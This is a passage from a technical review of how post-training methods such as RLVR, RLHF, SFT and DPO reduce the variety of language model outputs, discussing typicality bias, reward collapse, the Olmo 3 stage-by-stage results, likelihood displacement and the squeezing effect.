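A broader version of the exploration explanation has not been ruled out, however. If training reinforces only what the model currently samples, replay helps because the model doesn't have to sample a solution again for it to be reinforced. This is almost the same claim as the winner-takes-all account, since the factor p in the equation is the sampling frequency. The two accounts differ on what happens with unlimited rollouts. With enough rollouts, rare solutions would never drop out of the sample, but the common one would still pull ahead.

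The study comes close to testing this on its smallest model, where the researchers also tried replaying solutions in proportion to how often the model had found each one. This keeps old solutions in training but preserves the advantage of the common ones. Equal replay did better on both accuracy and variety across the five domains as a whole, which suggests that the weighting matters as well as the forgetting. But equal replay also changes the objective, because it adds a loss that is lowest when the stored solutions are equally probable, apart from differences in length. The success of replay is therefore good evidence that the model could produce the alternatives, but weaker evidence about why it stopped using them.

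A further test could count solutions that first appear late in training. If replay mainly prevents forgetting, that count should be about the same with and without it. Replay might increase the count, though, because Re:Max also raised the share of rollout groups that gave a learning signal.

### Problems that are too easy

Strong models already solve most of the standard MATH training set. *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that when every rollout is correct and the advantages vanish, the policy collapses into a few safe patterns. This problem arises on easy prompts, whereas the exploration account predicts that narrowing should be worst on hard ones.

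The winner-takes-all equation suggests that narrowing happens on the way to saturation. Zero advantages can't cause it by themselves, because they leave the policy unchanged. If the leader's margin, p₁ − p₂, is a fixed fraction of the success rate J, the rate of narrowing is proportional to J(1 − J). It is highest when the model succeeds half the time and close to zero when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. The prompts most at risk would therefore be those that go from partly solved to fully solved during training, and the common practice of keeping only problems with a success rate of 20–80% selects these. Once the model solves a problem every time, the reward does nothing to restore the lost solutions.

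Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, makes the narrowing last longer. At 99% accuracy, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.1, so dividing by it makes the drift towards the leading answer about ten times as strong in a large group.

Liang and colleagues' remedy, Mixed-CUTS, samples half of the rollouts normally and changes how the model samples the other half. In the altered half, the model starts normally, then picks each token uniformly at random from the most likely candidates above a minimum probability. These rollouts contain more mistakes on easy problems, so the group again includes both successes and failures. The researchers also suggest that the contrast between the two halves provides a signal when all the answers are correct, but this can't be right if the reward depends only on correctness, because the advantages are then still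 zero.

They trained two small Qwen3 models on MATH and tested them on harder competition problems. These are the results for AIME 2025:

| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, before training | 11.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 22.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Mixed-CUTS | 28.1% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21.5% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 26.6% | 57.9% |
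| Qwen3-4B, Mixed-CUTS | 41.7% | 71.9% |

The gains are large, especially for the 4-billion-parameter model, and they come from changing the sampling while keeping the reward and the number of rollouts the same. This supports a role for exploration even on easy data, although longer answers could account for some of the improvement. The larger model's answers peaked above 1,800 tokens under Mixed-CUTS, compared with about 1,200 under GRPO. The results are weaker evidence about mode collapse. Ordinary GRPO raised pass@16 over the starting model in both cases, its token entropy stayed roughly level, and the study did not count different solutions to the same problem.

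This kind of saturation happens only with rewards that have a ceiling. In RLHF, two good responses seldom get identical scores, so training keeps favouring the higher-scoring one even after both are good enough for any user. If the reward model scores one acceptable metaphor 0.1 higher than another, training shifts the policy towards it until the KL penalty offsets the difference in reward. At β = 0.01, that happens only when the odds have shifted by a factor of 22,000.

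## Raters and reward signals that favour familiar answers

With a weak KL penalty, RLHF turns slight differences in reward into near-certain choices. If raters slightly prefer familiar text, the more familiar of two equally good answers earns a higher reward, so training favours it.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias. They base it on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before, and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. To measure familiarity, they use the log-probability that a base model gives to a response. They then write the reward as

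r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the response's real quality, α is the weight on typicality, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

When α is zero, γ equals 1 and equally good answers keep the proportions they had under the reference model. A positive α makes those proportions more unequal. For example, if the reference model gives three equally good answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, γ = 2 changes those shares to 78%, 20% and 2%.

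To estimate α, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The team selected 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the response that a base model found more likely also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When the difference in log-probability increased by one standard deviation, the odds of a higher helpfulness rating rose by 42–47%. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

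These are good reasons to think the preference exists, but it may not be purely a bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. The regression also did not control for length. Later tokens in a response are often easier to predict, so part of the effect could be a preference for longer answers.

The size of the effect on a trained model is also uncertain, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, but the team estimated α from the average per token. For a one-token answer the two are the same, so with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and the leading answer in the example would get 99% of the probability. For a 100-token answer, the weight on the total log-probability is only 0.0057, so γ is about 1.06, which is roughly like lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.95. With β = 0.01, γ would be 1.57 for the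 same answer. The measured bias could therefore explain why a model repeats one number more easily than why it repeats one story, if an estimate from longer responses applies to single tokens at all. Even then, it would not explain the 97 that Janus found, because 97 was not the base model's most likely answer.

In a second test, the team measured how often five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in four other preference datasets. The figures ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% is chance. This test did not control for quality, and GPT-4 supplied the labels for one dataset. Agreement was lowest, at 52–56%, on human judgements of summaries. Summarisation is also the task where Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF clearly narrowed the output, so typicality bias may not have been the main cause there.

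*Verbalized Sampling* is best known for its remedy, prompting the model for several answers with their probabilities. It leaves correcting biased reward models to future work. The most direct test of typicality bias would be to remove the typicality term from the reward, repeat the training, and measure how much variety survives. Typicality bias can't fully explain the narrowing, because RLVR narrows the range of correct solutions without any raters.

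### When the rater is a model

Many developers now use language models as raters. If fine-tuning made models favour predictable text when judging, as well as write more predictably, each generation could push the next towards safer answers. *OffsetBias* (2024) gives some reason to worry about this. It describes a "familiar knowledge bias", in which judge models prefer a response containing commonly known facts or idioms to one that follows the instruction exactly.

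Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether fine-tuning strengthens models' preference for predictable text. They had two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories at each stage of training and judge which was better in pairs of stories by the other family. The fine-tuned versions wrote more predictable stories, but no fine-tuned version's estimated preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point above its base model's. The study used only ten prompts, so the estimate is imprecise, and the true increase could be as large as about five points for the pairs that differed most.

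The fine-tuned judges had more trouble with the word "creative". Nik Khah and Bahreini also showed each judge pairs made up of a story and the same words in random order, and asked which was more creative. Both base models reliably chose the real story, but none of the fine-tuned judges did, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. When asked which text was better, all of them reliably chose the real story. A developer who uses a small judge like these to reward creativity might therefore get incoherence instead of variety.

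### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

A model's habit is usually hard to trace to a particular reward, because developers seldom publish their training data or reward signals. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an exception. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4.

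The first clue was that goblin mentions were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. If these words had no effect on the reward, the figure would have been around 50%. OpenAI did not report how much higher the scores were.

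The developers had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But mentions also rose without those instructions, starting from a much lower level and increasing by nearly the same proportion as with them. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so a reward in one setting can change behaviour in another.

OpenAI also describes a loop that could carry the habit into later models. The reward makes creature words more common in rollouts, developers reuse some of those rollouts as SFT examples, and the next model learns the words by imitation. GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality turned off. This fits the loop, but OpenAI did not report a training run that removed only the SFT examples, so it is unclear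 how much they contributed.

Too little exploration can't have started this habit, because the model had to sample a creature metaphor before the reward could reinforce it. Wider sampling would probably have found the metaphor sooner. Typicality bias doesn't explain the habit well either, because goblins are far from the most predictable choice for a metaphor. The reward favoured an unusual metaphor, and training then made it familiar. But OpenAI counted words rather than kinds of answer, so the case is better evidence of how a habit becomes entrenched than of a general loss of variety.

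Imitation can also entrench a habit without such a reward. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced an open model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

After finding the cause, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

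### One scale for raters who disagree

Even when raters share no bias, the way developers combine their judgements can narrow a model's output. Developers usually ask raters which of two responses is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that people disagree about this for sensible reasons, such as how much detail they want, how much expertise the answer should assume, and personal taste. A standard reward model still gives each response a single score.

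Suppose raters compare a funny poem, a sad poem and a bland one. 45% of them rank the poems funny, bland, sad, and another 45% rank them sad, bland, funny. The remaining 10% like the bland poem best and split evenly over the other two. The bland poem then beats each of the others in 55% of comparisons, although only 10% of raters like it best. Its score is therefore higher than theirs by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the reference model writes all three equally often, the best policy at β = 0.05 writes the bland poem more than 96% of the time.

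The size of a reward gap partly reflects disagreement, since a 55% majority produces a smaller gap than a 95% majority. But a small gap can't show whether everyone is nearly indifferent or two groups have strong and opposite tastes. Some datasets lose even more of this information. *Diverging Preferences* notes that the published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples on which annotators disagreed strongly.

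One possible remedy is to ask raters separate questions, such as whether a response is funny, moving or accurate, and keep the scores apart. The developer must then decide how to use several scores, and averaging them would bring back the original problem. The single-scale argument also does little to explain why a model asked for a random number would favour 97, since it is hard to think of a group of raters who would prefer that number.

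In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to a minority's preferences. They had GPT-4 play two groups of raters with different preferences, mixed the groups in different proportions, and trained a single reward model on the combined judgements. The table shows how often the reward model predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Majority raters per minority rater | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
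|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a majority-to-minority ratio of two to one, the reward model was already slightly worse than chance at predicting the minority's choices. The language model trained with it beat its starting version 57.8% of the time by the majority's standards but only 44.0% by the minority's. Chakraborty and colleagues then learned a separate reward for each group and trained at every step on whichever group was worse off. The win rates became 57.5% for the majority and 60.0% for the minority. These figures don't measure how varied the model's answers are, since a model could satisfy both groups while giving the same answer every time.

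To preserve disagreement among people, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models so that the share preferring one response matches the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people favour the first of two responses, reward models with about 60% of the total weight should too. These sets matched human disagreement better than the best possible single reward that always prefers one of the two responses. A developer could train a policy on each reward and choose one at random for each request, which would maintain variety over many requests even if each policy had collapsed.

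Both methods assume that the preference data contains people's different tastes. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that it may not, because the candidate responses are too similar. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses to everyday prompts. The responses differed in whether they expressed secular or traditional values, and in whether they stressed self-expression or security. People's choices varied widely within every country, but 21 language models responding in English almost always favoured secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

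Preference datasets typically show a rater at most four responses, and the rater can't choose a kind of response that isn't among them. In one study, when researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and one stressing security only 30%. The researchers used responses sampled this way to try to teach models preferences for such responses with four methods, including SFT and DPO, and all four struggled. When they instead asked one model to write four responses with diverse values in a single output, the figures rose to 60% and 53%, and all four methods learned the preferences much better. Candidates from one model prompted this way also worked much better than candidates sampled independently from 21 models.

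This is an exploration problem that arises before reinforcement learning begins. The models could write the missing responses but seldom did, so raters never compared them. The reward model therefore has to predict how raters would score such responses without having been trained on those comparisons. More exploration during RLHF would help only if the predictions were right or developers collected new judgements.

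### Reward collapse

*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes how a reward model can end up spreading its scores the same way for every prompt, even if the raters are perfect. A ranking records which response is better but not by how much, and the usual training loss favours widening the gap between the scores of every ranked pair. If training continues until the reward model fits the rankings almost perfectly, the same spacing of scores minimises the loss for every prompt.

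In the simplest case, with three ranked responses and scores between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest when the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. Three almost equally good stories get these scores, and so do one correct answer and two wrong ones. Small differences between the stories therefore become large gaps in reward, and one of the wrong answers gets 0.5 just for ranking above the other.

The researchers observed this when they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model for ten passes over 128 questions from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, each with five ranked answers. The set of five scores gradually became nearly the same for every question. In a second experiment, they used answer length as the true reward, with lengths spread evenly for prompts labelled open-ended and clustered around two values for prompts labelled closed. The standard loss produced the same pattern of scores for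 both types, while a loss that depended on the type of prompt gave the two types different patterns.

Song and colleagues suspect that reward collapse contributes to mode collapse, but they did not train a language model on the collapsed rewards. Their fix might not help variety much, because it spreads the scores for open-ended prompts evenly between 0 and 1. If eight equally likely stories get evenly spaced scores, the best policy at β = 0.1 writes the top one 76% of the time. For the policy to keep writing several of them, the reward model would need to give all the good ones about the same score.

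Reward collapse also depends on training the reward model for a long time, but developers often stop earlier. A milder version may be more common. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) finds that the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses can depend too much on the responses and too little on the prompt. Such a model would favour the same style whatever the user asked for.

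### When raters can't tell which answer is right

On a hard prompt, raters may be unable to check whether an answer is correct. Their choices then depend less on quality and relatively more on familiarity. For example, suppose correctness adds 2 points of reward when raters can recognise it, while a wrong answer gets 0.57 points for its more familiar form. Under the standard preference model, raters choose the correct answer 81% of the time. If the question is so hard that correctness adds only 0.2 points, they choose it 41% of the time, and training favours the wrong answer.

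There is indirect evidence for this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and that annotators who are unsure but have to give a rating may not be expressing a preference. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that, on reasoning problems, reward models score solutions more on internal consistency than on whether they address the question. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, RLHF made people more likely to accept wrong answers to difficult reading questions. But none of these results measures whether a preference for familiar text grows with difficulty, and the HelpSteer estimates of α are not split by difficulty. A direct test would estimate α separately for easy and hard questions with known answers, and check whether it is larger for the hard ones relative to the weight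 raters put on correctness.

Reward collapse would make the problem worse. If three responses to a hard prompt are all wrong, an overtrained reward model still scores them 1, 0.5 and 0, so the best-looking wrong answer gets the same score as a correct answer to an easy question.

If raters do rely more on familiarity when a question is hard, collapse should be more severe on hard prompts. Too little exploration would produce the same pattern, so finding it would not show which explanation is right. To separate them, researchers could take hard prompts on which the language model keeps giving one poor answer, write a good but unusual answer to each, and have the original raters and reward model compare the two. If both rate the new answer higher, the problem is more likely that the language model fails to sample it. If both rate the old answer higher, better exploration would not help.

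## Narrowing in supervised fine-tuning and DPO

SFT and DPO are a useful test of the exploration hypothesis because the model doesn't sample during either stage, so its own failure to explore can't cause any narrowing there. text-davinci-002 gave fixed answers, an early sign of such narrowing, but outsiders couldn't inspect its training examples.

Later studies disagreed about which training stage causes narrowing. According to the review of earlier work in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) traced narrowing in creative tasks to the reward-based step, while other groups traced it to DPO in stories and to SFT in reasoning. Each group used its own models and training data, so the disagreement may come from the data as much as from the methods.

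### Three training lines from one base model

The study of post-training examines Olmo 3, a family of open models developed by the Allen Institute for AI, which released the weights after every training stage. It covers 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, that come from one base model through three training paths.

In the Think line, SFT used about 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning, all generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Next came DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, then RLVR without a KL penalty. The Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT model and had its own SFT stage, with 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources and without written-out reasoning, before DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or training lengths.

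The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The prompts came from 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. The researchers measured variety mainly by the average embedding distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

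| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

By the end of DPO, the Think and Instruct lines had each lost more than 60% of the base model's variety. Reinforcement learning then changed variety by only about five points in either direction. Most of the narrowing in these models therefore happened in training stages where the model wasn't generating samples.

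The Instruct figure for SFT compares the model with the base model, but this stage began with the Think line's SFT model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. The second round of SFT therefore raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. Some of the regained variety came from mistakes, since accuracy on the school word problems in GSM8K fell from 92% to 73%. But the average distance between correct answers to these problems also rose, from 0.060 to 0.098, so SFT can widen a model's answers as well as narrow them. The researchers credit the wider range of sources, but the two sets of examples also differed in content and format, so the study can't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

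The effect of DPO depended heavily on the task. In the Instruct line, it removed a further 63% of the base model's variety on predicting a program's output and 53% on one set of news summaries, but it added 21% on GSM8K. RLVR then removed 37% on GSM8K, more than it removed on any other task. DPO removed little variety from the Think line, perhaps because little was left.

On story prompts, the final Think model used more varied wording than the base model, and its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. But over the same training, the average embedding distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This loss of variety came with a large gain in quality, as a language model judge preferred the final model's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

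The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety than the 93% suggests, because most of these models had learned little, and a model that hardly changes will keep its variety. The four standard versions got 50–61% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. However, one version trained longer on code improved from below 20% to about 67% on the programming test HumanEval. Its correct programs were about as varied in structure as the base model's (0.58 against 0.59), although a measure based on code embeddings fell from 0.17 to 0.12. This is only one model on one test, and the RLVR results in all three lines may not carry over to RLHF with a learned reward.

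The researchers also stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning before answering. They say this did not restore variety on any task, and conclude that the narrowing must be in the weights, not the format. Their results support this for mathematics and most other tasks, but not for summaries. On Reddit posts, the distance between the final Think model's summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got much worse, beating the reference summaries 13% of the time instead of 38%, so the added variety may not have been useful.

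### Lost mistakes and lost alternatives

The researchers measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers, first over all 16 answers and then over only the correct ones, to separate real narrowing from the removal of errors. On GSM8K, the distance over all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Over correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. By this calculation, about 70% of the loss was real narrowing, and the rest came from fewer mistakes.

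The researchers estimate that real narrowing accounts for 57–64% of the loss of variety in mathematics, 83% in following formatting instructions, 38% on a set of basic Python problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval. Their table of results implies higher shares for the final Think model on some tasks, such as 65% on the basic Python problems, so the shares depend on which models are compared. In both sets of figures, real narrowing accounts for more than half the loss in mathematics. But a base model often adds stray text around a correct answer, and the measure counts that text as variety too.

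The researchers also report that easier tasks narrowed more. After SFT, the Think model kept 36% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, where it was right 92% of the time, and 54% on competition geometry, where it was right half the time. They suggest that easy tasks tend to have one dominant method. The pattern disappears when the comparison includes all eight tasks with checkable answers:

| Task | Accuracy of the Think model after SFT | Share of base model's variety kept |
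|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92% | 36% |
| HumanEval | 87% | 27% |
| Formatting instructions | 78% | 55% |
| Competition algebra | 76% | 37% |
| Competition geometry | 50% | 54% |
| Basic Python problems | 41% | 28% |
| Predicting program output | 19% | 40% |
| TruthfulQA | 10% | 34% |

The correlation between the two columns is close to zero. Both columns are also averages for whole tasks, and a task with low average accuracy can contain many prompts that the model always gets right. So the study gives little support to the idea that narrowing is generally worse on easy prompts, and none to the idea that it is worse on hard ones.

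TruthfulQA consists of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The base model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 28.5% of the questions. This fell to 21.5% after the Think line's SFT and 13.8% after DPO, then rose to 19.3% after RLVR. Taking the most common of the 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, which suggests that the models were converging on the misconceptions. On these hard prompts, fine-tuning without any sampling during training made the model less likely to produce a correct answer.

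### How closely SFT copies the variety of its data

The SFT loss is lowest when the model produces each kind of response as often as the examples do. If 80% of the example metaphors compare time to a river, the best-fitting model makes that comparison in 80% of its metaphors. Fine-tuning on examples with little variety should therefore produce a model whose responses vary little.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) drew training sets of about 200,000 stories each from a collection of two million short synthetic stories labelled by topic. The stories in each set were spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. They then fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set, without using rewards, raters or rollouts. The fewer topics the set contained, the fewer the model wrote about. The same happened when they restricted the stories' personas.

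Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary data, the examples from the Tülu 3 recipe, and found that models which fitted the data better wrote less varied stories. Adding examples reduced variety further. Among released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones. This may be partly because larger models can fit the narrow fine-tuning data more closely. However, the released instruction-tuned models may also have gone through preference training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT.

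The team's remedy separates choosing what to write about from writing it. In pretraining, short tags before each passage describe its topic, setting, characters and other features, so the model learns to generate tags before text. The SFT examples also include tags, but the loss excludes the tag tokens. The model therefore learns to write a good response for given tags, while its choice of tags stays close to what it learned in pretraining. When a user asks for a story, the model first samples its own tags and then follows them.

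The team measured the entropy of eight features of the stories, such as genre and location. For the 2.5-billion-parameter models, average entropy was 8.56 for the standard base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 after SFT with the tags. The tags therefore recovered about 85% of the lost entropy, and average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks was almost unchanged (62.3% against 62.4%). The gain in entropy largely disappeared when the model had not seen tags in pretraining, or when it answered without sampling any. Both versions trained on the same responses, so the result is strong evidence that ordinary SFT narrows a model by teaching it which subjects to choose. The models were small, and the clearest results come from stories.

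If SFT copies the variety of its data, it should also restore variety to a collapsed model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested this with four small chat models and three large opinion surveys. The paper asked each model to answer as a member of a particular demographic group, then divided the probability that two of the model's answers match by the probability that two real respondents' answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people are, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices.

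Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples of real answers, all four had ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. On programming problems, two of the models began with more varied programs than people had submitted, and two with less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four towards the human level of variety. A ratio near 1 means only that a model spreads its answers about as widely as people do, not that it favours the same answers.

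Small datasets can make narrowing worse. Only one model had a ratio close to 1 on the surveys, and after fine-tuning on a few examples its ratio rose to 2.2 on one of them, then recovered with more examples. Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose people split 50/50 on a question, and small samples lead half of the fitted models to predict 60/40 and the other half 40/60. The predictions are right on average, but two answers sampled from the same model match 52% of the time instead of 50%. Random errors in fitting therefore tend to narrow a model even when they favour no particular answer. Other errors can make a model too varied, and Skobelev and colleagues found both kinds.

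Both studies' results fit the simple account in which SFT moves a model towards the variety of its examples, although they seem to disagree about whether more fine-tuning data helps. Fitting the data better removed variety in Springer and colleagues' experiments, where the data was narrower than the base model, and added it in the surveys, where the data was more varied than most of the starting models. The Instruct line's partial recovery also fits this account.

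### What the DPO loss leaves open

DPO can narrow a model in a way that ordinary SFT can't, because it also trains the model against particular responses. The DPO loss given earlier is −log σ(m), where

m = β log[ π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊) ] − β log[ π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋) ]

The reference model stays fixed, so only the two log-probabilities under the policy π contribute to the gradient. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), so a step of gradient descent changes the weights by

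Δθ ∝ β · (1 − σ(m)) · [ ∇log π(y₊) − ∇log π(y₋) ]

The bracket pushes the preferred response up and the rejected response down, and the factor in front of it sets how strongly. At the start of training m is 0, so 1 − σ(m) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy separates the two responses.

The loss depends only on the margin m, a difference between two logarithms, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less probable. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 10%, then the preferred one falls to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The loss goes down because the preferred response is now five times as likely as the rejected one. But the model produces the preferred response half as often as before, and 14 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that no rater compared.

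Lowering the probability of a rejected response can also widen the margin much more than raising the probability of a preferred one. Raising a preferred response from 50% to 100% adds log 2, or 0.69, to the difference in log-probabilities, while lowering a rejected response from 1% to 0.001% adds 6.9.

In the simple policy with one score per response, the preferred response would still gain probability, because the update raises its score, lowers the rejected response's score by the same amount, and leaves all other scores unchanged. In a real model, both responses can lose probability only because responses share weights, so an update aimed at one also changes others.

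### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses during training. They reproduced it in the simplest setting, with one training prompt and single-token responses. The prompt contains a statement, and the model has to say whether it agrees. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was one of the tokens whose probability rose most.

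Their explanation involves the model's token vectors. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the model's hidden state, and DPO moves the hidden state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. To see how this can go wrong, suppose each vector has two parts, agreement and plainness, with "Yes" at (1, 1), "No" at (−1, 1) and "Never" at (−2, 0). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (1, 1), which points towards agreement. Moving the hidden state by that amount adds 2 to the score of "Yes", leaves "No" unchanged and subtracts 2 from "Never".

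If the model began with 90% on "No" and 5% on each of the others, it now gives "No" 71%, "Yes" 29% and "Never" 0.5%. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown from 18 to 1 to about 133 to 1, as the loss requires, while the model has become much more likely to say the opposite. (The example leaves out the update to the token vectors themselves, which would help "No".)

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score for how similar the two responses look to the model:

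CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²

H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the model's hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses. A higher score means the two sums are more alike, and pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. When the team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over other responses, displacement lowered its refusal rate on a safety test from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high scores from the training data prevented this drop.

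Whether displacement narrows a model depends on where the lost probability goes. If it spreads over many other responses, variety can increase.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, argue that the part of the update that acts against the rejected response moves much of that response's probability to whatever was already most likely. For a single token, a step of size 1 against one option lowers that option's score by 1 minus its probability. It raises every other option's score by that option's own probability, so likely options get a larger boost than unlikely ones.

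Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A training step that penalizes the third answer changes their scores by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99. The table shows the result, along with the result of penalizing the first answer instead.

| Answer | Before | After a step against the third | After a step against the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.900 | 0.956 | 0.882 |
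| Second | 0.090 | 0.043 | 0.107 |
| Third | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Rejecting the least likely answer cuts the probability of the second most likely answer by more than half, even though that answer was not rejected. All of the lost probability goes to the most likely answer. Rejecting the most likely answer instead makes the answers slightly more varied.

This is why the source of the preference pairs matters. In ordinary DPO, other models or people have often written both responses, so the rejected one may already be very unlikely under the policy. Squeezing is strongest in that case. If the policy has just sampled the responses, the rejected one is more likely to be one of its common answers. Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason on-policy DPO often works better. They also found that during ordinary DPO, every response they tracked became less likely, including responses similar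 to the preferred one. They suggest that squeezing probability onto the most likely tokens could make a model repeat phrases.

The three-answer example leaves out the push towards the preferred response. At the first token where the two responses differ, the two pushes cancel for every token except the preferred and rejected ones, because the preceding text is the same. After that point, the responses have different contexts, so the pushes no longer cancel exactly. The strength of squeezing in a real model therefore depends on how much updates in one context affect others. The Olmo 3 results suggest that this strength varies a good deal, since DPO greatly reduced variety on some tasks and increased it on others.

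Later work tries to limit squeezing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes an optimiser that discourages such curvature. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, with a score that identifies harmful tokens before the model updates on them. Squeezing may therefore matter for reinforcement learning too, although there the policy trains on responses it sampled recently.

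### Preference pairs that are too difficult

Some preference pairs seem to do more harm than good. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured a pair's difficulty by how late in DPO training a model learns to separate its two responses. Models learned the pairs in a very consistent order across 40 runs with four models and different subsets of the data. Because this measure takes a lot of compute, they mostly used one that takes less. They trained a model on half of the pairs, calculated its loss on the other half, and counted the pairs with the highest loss as difficult.

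This difficulty is distinct from the difficulty of the prompt. A simple request can produce a difficult pair if the two responses are almost equally good, and a model may rank two responses easily even when it can't solve the problem they answer.

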